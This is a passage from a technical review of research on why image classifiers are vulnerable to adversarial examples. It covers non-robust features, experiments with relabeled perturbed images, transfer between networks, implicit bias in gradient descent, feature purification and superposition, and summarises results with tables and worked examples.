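### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the non-robust features. They trained an ordinary network, chose a target class t for each training image, made a targeted attack on the image with an L2 budget of 0.5, and labeled the result t. In one version, they chose t at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they moved every dog image slightly toward "frog" and labeled it "frog". To a person, every label in this second training set looks wrong.

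They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unperturbed images with the correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups, with an L2 budget of 3:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
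| Perturbed, labels shifted by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network unrelated to real frogs or dogs, the new networks should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With shifted labels, a network that learned from the visible content would call dogs frogs, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

For two classes, the design with shifted labels matches the definition of a non-robust feature exactly. The new label is t = −y, so

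E[ t · f(x + δ) ] = −E[ y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature predicts the new labels only if the perturbations reversed its correlation with the true labels. Accuracy on ordinary test images then depends on whether the feature was useful before the perturbations.

Goh objects that the definition allows mixtures. Engstrom and colleagues concede this, but they argue that the same experiment excludes mixtures as an explanation. In Goh's mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test set.

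Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. The new network, trained with shifted labels, was right on only 5.8% of the test images. It gave the shifted label on 65.5%, so it had learned from the visible content. The network trained on the original perturbations gave the shifted label on only 16.2%.

### Leaks, replications and other readings

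Random labels allow another explanation. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack always pushes the feature toward the new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a network could learn from. If the labels are swapped instead, the same attack changes the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would still associate it with the wrong class.

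In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training linear classifiers that could use only ten provably robust features. Training on the CIFAR-10 set with random labels gave 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, and training on the set with shifted labels gave 6.81%. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak may account for more of it than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound on the leak, because a deep network could exploit robust features that a linear classifier can't. The shifted labels are therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the random labels are.

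Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the effect, and that no replication attempt failed. But the size of the effect varies. With shifted labels on CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy, compared with the original 43.7%. When Nakkiran used L∞ perturbations of 8/255, the new network gave the true label on 23.7% of test images and the shifted label on 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite, 43.7% against 16.2%, and took it as a sign that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Which kind a network relies on more evidently depends on the attack and the network.

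A linear classifier helps to explain how a perturbation can contain so much information. The weight gradient is the error signal times the image, so a linear classifier that starts from zero ends up with weights that are sums of its training images, with positive and negative coefficients. For two classes, let w be the difference between the two rows of weights. The best L2 perturbation toward class t = ±1 is εt w/‖w‖, a scaled copy of what the classifier learned from the whole training set. Now train a new classifier from zero on n perturbed images with random labels. Its first step changes the difference between its rows in proportion to

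Σ t (x + εt w/‖w‖) = Σ t x + nε w/‖w‖

The first sum adds images with random signs, so its length grows only as √n, while the second term grows as n. For 50,000 images of length 28 and ε = 0.5, the first sum has length about 6,300 and the second term 25,000. After one step, the new classifier is therefore mostly a copy of the old one, even though it was trained on random labels. Kumano and colleagues have proved that, under certain conditions, networks learn successfully from such perturbations.

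Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network on images that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong predictions as labels, and the new network did well on ordinary test images. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as the same process that lets networks learn from perturbed images. For example, a mediocre model may label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network that learns this association from the mistake will classify many real frogs correctly.

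Their reply is reasonable, but Wallace's result weakens the inference that what a new network learns must consist of separate fragile patterns in the data. The new network can pick up part of the first network's function from the labels alone, or from the perturbations. Either way, what it picks up must be useful on real images, or its test accuracy would be at chance. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, is another possible explanation.

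Nakkiran pointed out that renaming the classes in the shifted-label experiment turns it into an attack on the training data. An attacker who imperceptibly perturbs every training image but keeps its correct label could make the trained CIFAR-10 classifier give a chosen wrong label on about 43.7% of ordinary images.

### Why a perturbation fools more than one network

Non-robust features would also explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed, provided that separately trained networks learn many of the same ones.

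Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with perturbations made on a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from them. The pattern held when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

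Five architectures is a small sample, and the ones most similar to a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data. Even so, the relationship is hard to explain if perturbations contain only errors specific to one network.

### Adversarial examples without learnable features

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, from different random starting weights, and changed the targeted attack so that each step followed

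−( ∇ₓ J(x, t) + average of ∇ₓ Jᵢ(x, y) )

The first gradient comes from the network under attack and makes the target t more likely. The average is over the ten other networks and keeps the true label y likely for them. The resulting perturbation avoids any change that would also mislead the others. Nakkiran then tested whether it fooled newly trained networks and whether a network could learn from it in the experiment with shifted labels:

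| Attack and budget | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack works almost every time, but a network trained on the examples it produces learns only their visible content. Nakkiran calls these examples "bugs", meaning flaws of one classifier that don't reflect the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the result strengthens their account of transfer, because the examples that no longer transfer also no longer contain anything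 to learn. The new data point fell close to the trend from the five architectures.

Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern in any natural sense. His artificial images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear classifier separates black from white even after each pixel changes by up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its output sharply between nearly identical images, which created adversarial examples close to other images as well.

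Paleka and Sanyal proved in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that fitting label noise causes adversarial vulnerability for any data distribution. This is a second way that training can make a network vulnerable, and clean labels or early stopping would prevent it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks would still be vulnerable without label noise, because they would still use predictive features that an attacker can reverse.

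### Fragile features on ordinary images

A feature's usefulness is an average over the data, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong class on some images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for unperturbed images that fragile features cause a network to misclassify. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the robust one was right on 2,140, which they call "jammed".

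If fragile features explain these differences, they helped the ordinary network more than twice as often as they hurt it, which fits the definition of a useful feature well. Overall, the ordinary network classified 2,862 more clean images correctly than the other network, a gap of 5.7 points in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by filtering fine detail out of the jammed images. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of them correctly, up from zero. The same filter lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had originally classified correctly. When they combined the fine detail of jammed images with the coarse content of other images, the network gave the new image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore misleads the network only in combination with the original image, which suggests that the effect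 of a non-robust feature may depend on the rest of the image.

However, disagreement between two networks is weak evidence of a fragile feature, because two ordinary networks trained from different random starts also make different mistakes. The jammed set contains only images that the ordinary network got wrong, so the network's accuracy on them can only rise, and almost any small change to the images would correct some of its mistakes. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the jammed set and 873 others into it. Many of these images may lie close to a boundary between classes.

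The jammed images also differ between architectures. The number of images shared by two sets, divided by the number in either set, was typically below 0.15. For two random sets of this size, the ratio would be about 0.02, so the data affect which images go wrong, though much depends on the network.

Li and colleagues also questioned how much fragile features belong to the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, Li's group argued that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labels. This doesn't contradict the results with shifted labels, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness by correlation with a label and tested it with supervised networks. But it suggests that the features are properties of a particular task more than of images in general, so a network that learned without those labels might not use them.

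### How much vulnerability the account covers

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples use features of the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture but different random starts. They measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of those four, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the original and target classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as replacing the original with a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the perturbation has little effect on networks other than the one attacked.

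Two checks support the measure. When Crawford and colleagues made perturbations by Nakkiran's method, which keeps the measured value low, networks trained on them with shifted labels reached only 7.8% accuracy. With these perturbations, the attacked network also returned to the original label in 85.7% of cases after a random flip, crop, small rotation or colour change of the kind used in training, whereas ordinary perturbations kept their target label in 95.1% of cases.

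The table gives their results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under a targeted L∞ attack. The "bugs" columns give the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.05.

| Budget | Ordinary network, accuracy under attack | Ordinary network, bugs | Adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network, bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
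| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

With perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also changed the outputs of the other networks, but with a limit of 1/255, about half did not. Bugs seem to need smaller perturbations, and the attack switches to shared features once the limit is high enough.

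The two weaknesses also respond differently to training for flatness, which protected the network against bugs without making its features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training toward the flat minima that Ma and Ying studied, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network.

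These shares cover only the adversarial examples that a standard attack finds. At 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs, Nakkiran's attack produced a non-transferring example for nearly every image. A single image can have adversarial examples of both kinds, so the shares don't measure how much vulnerability would remain if the fragile features disappeared.

The measure probably also overcounts features of the data. The four comparison networks had the same architecture, training method and training set as the network under attack, so the measure would count any flaw that this combination always produces as a feature. The experiments with shifted labels show that at least some of what ordinary attacks change is useful on new images, and the filtered images show that the choice of data can greatly affect robustness at small budgets. Non-robust features therefore account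 for a substantial part of what standard attacks exploit in ordinary networks, probably most of it at 8/255. They do not account for Nakkiran's examples, the black and white squares, or about half of the successful attacks at 1/255.

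## Why ordinary training yields functions that are easy to perturb

Nakkiran's black and white squares were easy to classify robustly, yet a ResNet-18 became fragile after enough training on them. Several researchers think something similar happens with real images. In their view, gradient descent reaches some functions much more readily than others, and the ones it reaches are sensitive to small changes in the input.

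Researchers disagree about why ordinary training yields functions that are easy to perturb. Some attribute this to units that behave almost linearly, or to the size of the random starting weights. Others attribute it to gradient descent's tendency to find small weights, or to the crowding of many features into few dimensions. The first two explanations concern whether gradient descent can train the network at all, and the crowding explanation concerns how large the network has to be.

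### Many small changes to a linear score

On the classifier of 3s and 7s, the fast gradient sign method moved every pixel by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight. For any linear score w · x, each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible change in the score is

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε m n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. With the same m and ε, an attacker could shift its score 192 times as far.

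Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to steganography, or hiding a message inside a picture. A linear classifier responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, even if the rest is much stronger.

They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because their designers want them to be easy to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of every unit it passes through. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has a slope of 0.25 at an input of 0 but only 0.000045 at an input of 10. A unit on the flat part of the curve therefore blocks almost all the error signal. A ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever it is active. For this reason, designers prefer ReLUs and similar units, and tune sigmoid networks to stay near the steep, almost linear middle of the curve.

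A unit with a flat activation shrinks the error signal passing back through it, which weakens both the input gradient used for attacks and the weight gradients used to train every earlier layer. Reducing the attack gradient this way therefore conflicts with training. A small first-layer weight matrix avoids the conflict because it shrinks the input gradient but leaves the weight gradient large.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a strongly nonlinear alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit responds strongly only to images close to a stored template. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 made a linear softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. It made a shallow RBF network mislabel 55.4%, and the average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. On ordinary digits, the RBF network's average confidence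 was 60.6%.

Shallow RBF networks don't generalize very well, so Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with quadratic units. Every network nonlinear enough to resist the perturbations had high training error when trained with stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", but hoped that more powerful training methods would eventually overcome this tradeoff.

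The RBF result is limited evidence because it comes from a one-step attack. An RBF unit's response falls off exponentially with distance, so its gradient can vanish too, and a modern attack might succeed more often. The failed training runs are more direct evidence, though they show only that the methods of 2014 could not train those networks. Lipschitz-bounded networks such as LipNeXt have since been trained successfully, with small but guaranteed robustness.

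Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why different networks often make the same mistake on an adversarial image. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same data end up with similar weights, so if deep networks behave like linear classifiers, one perturbation should push them all toward the same wrong class. They made adversarial digits on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. When a linear softmax classifier also got such a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. These results fit the linear explanation, but they would also fit shared non-robust features, which a linear classifier can learn too.

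### How vulnerability grows with image size

Under the formula ε m n, vulnerability rises in proportion to the number of pixel values, n, if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that m shrinks as images get larger. Designers usually draw a unit's starting weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. If the variance is 1/n and the weights follow a normal distribution, the average size of a weight is about 0.8/√n. The largest change in the score is then about 0.8 ε√n, so it grows with the square root of n.

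The table compares the two predictions for a single linear unit and ε = 8/255:

| Images | Values per image | Change in score, average weight 0.05 | Change in score, random starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 236 | 9.7 |

If the pixels have a typical size of 0.5, a unit with random starting weights gives scores of about 0.5 at every image size. The attacker's change to the score exceeds 0.5 for a digit and is nearly 20 times that for an ImageNet picture.

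Smaller starting weights would not solve the problem. To stop the change from growing, the weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n, which would make each unit's output √n times smaller than usual. If every unit has 784 inputs, the signal becomes 28 times weaker at each layer. After ten layers it is about 3 × 10¹⁴ times too weak, and training fails. Shrinking only the first layer's weights would leave the label as easy to change as before, as in the earlier classifier with weights of 0.01.

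The unit could instead use the similarity between neighbouring pixels. If all its weights equal 1/n, its score is the average brightness of the image, which the attacker can change by at most ε at any image size. Independent random weights don't average the pixels this way. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found smaller input gradients in networks that average neighbouring values than in networks that skip some positions.

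The square-root growth provably holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, whatever the number and arrangement of layers. The proof assumes the usual random starting weights and treats half of the ReLUs as inactive, independently of the weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

The assumptions fail once training begins, so the researchers checked the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the input gradient, measured as the sum of its absolute values, grew roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. The networks for larger images were also more vulnerable to changes of 0.08% of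 the pixel range.

This experiment separates the effect of training from that of the data better than most. Every version of the dataset contained the same pictures, so the larger images had no new fragile patterns for predicting the label. A network could have removed the extra vulnerability by averaging the copies of each pixel, but ordinary training didn't produce that solution. Adversarial training made vulnerability depend less on image size and, at high enough strength, eliminated the dependence. Clean accuracy barely fell until the dependence had nearly disappeared.

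Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during ordinary training, the input gradient shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. They suggest that away from the training images, a network may return to the properties it had with its random starting weights. They also found that training beyond the point of lowest training loss could still improve test accuracy but severely reduce robustness.

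### Exact measurements along a line

If linearity causes adversarial examples, a network should be close to linear between an image and its adversarial copy. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to check this exactly.

A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces. Along a straight line from one image to another, the network moves to a new piece whenever a unit switches on or off. For example, if the input to a first-layer unit falls steadily from 3 to −1 along the line, the unit switches off three quarters of the way along. Sotoudeh and Thakur's program finds every point where a first-layer unit switches, and these points divide the line into segments. It then repeats the calculation within each segment for the next layer, and continues through the remaining layers. The result covers every point on the line, whereas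 sampling could miss a sudden change between samples.

They ran the program on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, along lines from ordinary images to copies perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas each line would have stayed in one piece if the network were strictly linear there. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, lines in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length as lines in random directions.

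Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation was false.

The measurements rule out strict linearity, but an attacker doesn't need the slope to stay constant. The attacker only needs the original gradient direction to stay useful, and the measurements allow for that. For example, if the gradient kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its original length, the error would be 250%, yet a single step along the original gradient would work even better than a linear calculation predicts.

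For perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even under an attack with many steps. Networks may be close enough to linear for the gradient to be a good predictor at this size, but far from linear at the much larger 8/255 that researchers usually test.

Another finding by Sotoudeh and Thakur is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. Measured along the same lines, networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks. If excessive linearity were the problem, robust training should have made the networks less linear. The steepness of the function seems to matter more. The average brightness of an image, for example, is a linear function but a shallow one, so an attacker who can change each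 pixel by only ε can change it very little.

### Why small weights can favour fragile solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network with a hidden layer can represent a robust function, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Later researchers went further and proved that, for certain small networks, gradient descent favours a fragile solution over a robust one that fits the training data equally well.

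Their proofs start from what happens late in training. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so even after a network labels every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, but the ratios between them converge. For networks like those in the proofs, the ratios approach those of a candidate solution to the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Gradient descent therefore tends to fit the data with small weights, even though the loss doesn't include this goal. This tendency is called implicit bias.

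Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that classify inputs as y = +1 or y = −1. The training inputs have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and are nearly perpendicular to one another. They proved that, under these conditions, every candidate solution to the small-weights problem is fragile, although a robust network with the same architecture also fits the training set.

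A simplified example shows why. Take 2,500 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and exactly perpendicular to the others. The linear classifier

w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y₂₅₀₀x₂₅₀₀) / 10,000

gives every training input a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires. The length of w is 0.5, so an attacker can bring any of these scores to zero by moving the input a distance of 2 along w. The inputs themselves are 141 apart.

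A much more robust network gives each training input its own hidden unit:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ · ReLU( 2xᵢ · x / 10,000 − 1 )

At each training input, that input's own unit outputs 1 and all the others output 0, so the score again matches the label. No perturbation shorter than 50 can change the label, because none can switch that unit off or another one on. This network withstands perturbations 25 times as long as those the linear classifier withstands, but it needs far larger weights. If we write the linear classifier with two ReLUs and balance the weights before and after each hidden unit, its squared weights add up to 2. The robust network's squared weights and biases add up to about 5,000, or 100 without the biases.

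The linear classifier can use small weights because all the training inputs share the same weight vector, but this also means that a small step along w reduces the score for every member of a class at once. The proof relies on the same effect. In any candidate solution, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. Moving along y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … raises the input to every unit that pushes the output toward class +1 and lowers the input to every unit that pushes it toward class −1. Moving in the opposite direction does the reverse.

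The assumptions are far from ordinary image data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, where at most 3,072 directions can be mutually perpendicular. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) relaxes this condition by letting the inputs form clusters, each with any number of examples, and requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular. It shows that the trained network correctly labels new inputs from the clusters but is still fragile, although a robust network exists. The fragility therefore can't result from memorizing too few examples.

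Both results cover networks with one hidden layer, trained by an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited time. They are compatible with Ma and Ying's finding that stochastic gradient descent with larger steps limits the input gradient, because a function with a small gradient can still be easy to perturb. In the linear example, the gradient of the score has a length of only 0.5, but an attacker can change the label with a perturbation one fiftieth as long as the input.

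### Small mixtures left in the weights

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) follows training from random starting weights and identifies the part of each weight vector that makes the network fragile. In the paper's model of the data, each image is a combination of a few patterns (about k), plus noise. The patterns come from a large dictionary of d mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The label depends on the sum of the patterns' strengths, each multiplied by a fixed positive or negative coefficient.

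A linear classifier is fragile on these data because it has to respond to all d patterns. An attacker can alter the label by changing every pattern's strength slightly. Ignoring constants, this takes a perturbation of length 1/√d. A hidden unit with a threshold can ignore such small changes and respond only to patterns that are present, so the attacker has to concentrate on about k patterns and needs a perturbation of length about 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, the lengths are 0.01 and 0.2. In this model, nonlinearity protects the network, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected.

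Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network of thresholded ReLUs trained on unperturbed images learns the right patterns, but not in pure form. A typical useful unit ends up with weights close to

w ≈ (one pattern) + (k/d) × (the sum of all other patterns, each with its coefficient)

In the second part, called a dense mixture, each pattern has a weight of only 0.0025 for the same d and k, but the mixture contains almost 10,000 patterns, so its length is about 0.25. An ordinary image contains 25 patterns with strengths of about 0.2 and varying signs, so the mixture's response to it is about 0.0025 × 0.2 × √25 = 0.0025, which is negligible. But a perturbation of length 0.1 in the direction of the mixture changes the mixture's response by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, ten times as much.

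At each step, gradient descent moves a unit's weights toward the images that activate it, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. Averaged over many images, this movement always has a positive component along the sum of all the patterns weighted by their coefficients, because that sum determines the label. Each step therefore adds a little of this mixture to the weights, and later steps don't remove it because it hardly affects the loss on ordinary images. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the mixture builds up even if training starts from pure patterns.

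The trained network provably has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy against perturbations of length near 1/√k. More data or training doesn't help. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same length, with only a small change to the weights. The mixtures don't depend on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools separately trained networks.

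These results apply in the limit of very large d, so the numbers above illustrate the mechanism but don't predict actual robust accuracy. The proof also simplifies training by changing the biases on a fixed schedule, keeping the output weights constant, and starting adversarial training from a network already trained on ordinary images.

Experiments with real networks partly support the theory. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li started with a ResNet-34 that had more than 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy to more than 42%, while the weights of most units kept nearly the same direction. But clean accuracy fell, though it stayed above 65%. In the theoretical model, removing the mixtures barely lowers clean accuracy, so adversarial training must have removed something else from the real network as well, or removed the mixtures imperfectly.

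Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the fragility to gradient descent and the data together. In their model, a robust network would also minimize the ordinary training loss, so the data alone don't make the network fragile. Gradient descent alone doesn't either, because on some other data, such as certain mixtures of normal distributions, it finds the most robust classifier. The dense mixture also resembles a non-robust feature in that it correlates with the label, but the network could classify the images just as well without it.

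Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give non-robust features a larger role. In their model, images with several possible labels contain sparse robust features and dense non-robust features. They proved that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, so perturbations that reverse those features fool the network. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the others. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, adversarial training mostly cleans up features the network has already learned. The difference matters for clean accuracy on real images, because suppressing a predictive feature removes useful evidence, while cleaning up a learned feature doesn't necessarily do so.

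### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers often treat each feature of a neural network as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well as long as few features are active at once. The overlap causes interference between features. If feature i has strength a, another feature j appears to have a strength of a times the overlap between their directions.

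Suppose the layer represents 100 features as directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible over its 20 dimensions. The squares of each feature's overlaps with the other 99 then add up to 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. A single active feature of strength 1 produces false readings of about 0.2 in other features, which the network can suppress by subtracting a constant.

An attacker can perturb the other 99 features in proportion to their overlaps with one target feature, using a perturbation of total length 0.1. Each of the 99 changes by only about 0.01, but the target's reading changes by 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, as much as it would if another feature appeared at full strength. If the attacker also perturbs the target itself, the greatest possible change is 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, compared with 0.1 in a layer without superposition. The 5 is the number of features per dimension, so in this simple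 layer, each feature becomes easier to disturb as more features share each dimension.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports that adversarial vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for a causal connection using the same kind of network. The network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them with ReLUs. The attack looks for a perturbation that raises the reconstruction error and whose L2 length is 10% of the average input's. There are no class labels, so vulnerability here means poor reconstruction rather than misclassification.

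One experiment varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data in which the share of active features ranged from 100% down to 10%. When features are active less often, a network packs more of them into each dimension. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped sharply when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This is probably because an active feature gives its opposite a negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero.

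In the other direction, networks trained on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data, and the average interference between their features was about half as large. They were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

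Changing the sparsity of the data also changes the inputs that the attacker perturbs, so the first set of experiments doesn't fully isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. The adversarially trained networks provide further evidence, because they have less superposition on the same data and are less vulnerable.

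The evidence from a real classifier covers only the second direction, because nobody knows how to change the superposition in such a network without changing other things. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations using a small number of learned features, and its error should be larger when there are more features and more interference. The error was lower for the more robust networks, whether the autoencoder was allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features.

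Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition. But a sparse autoencoder may also do better on a robust network because the network's activations vary in simpler ways, or because its features are closer to the straight directions the autoencoder assumes. The lower error therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

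They also counted the active features in the autoencoders. In the last stage of the ResNet-18, projected gradient descent raised the average count from 126 to 351, as we would expect if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Part of the larger increase may come from the autoencoder, which had to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on.

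Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise connect attacks with interference, using toy models and public datasets.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable tradeoff between robustness and capacity. Superposition lets a small network simulate a much larger, sparsely active one, and without superposition the network loses that extra capacity. Superposition would then be a shared cause of vulnerability and learnability, in the sense of capacity. It would also explain why Mądry and colleagues needed larger networks for robust training.

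Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training may reduce superposition because the network drops non-robust features and has fewer left to store. Elimadi trained the same toy network on data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

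The construction of the data nearly guarantees this outcome. The strong features dominate the average length of an input, and the attack's length is 10% of that average, or roughly 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can erase or fake any weak feature with a fraction of the allowed length. Dropping the weak features also adds very little to the network's squared reconstruction error. The experiment shows that non-robust features and superposition can be two parts of one process. Whether robust image classifiers drop features for the same reason is still unknown.

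### When a different training method could help

The theorems about two-layer networks are the strongest reason to hope for a better training method. In all three settings where the fragility comes from implicit bias or dense mixtures, a robust network also fits the data, so a training method that led to a different solution could avoid the fragility without losing accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training does this for their data. The extra vulnerability of enlarged images also looks avoidable, since adversarial training removed most of it with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

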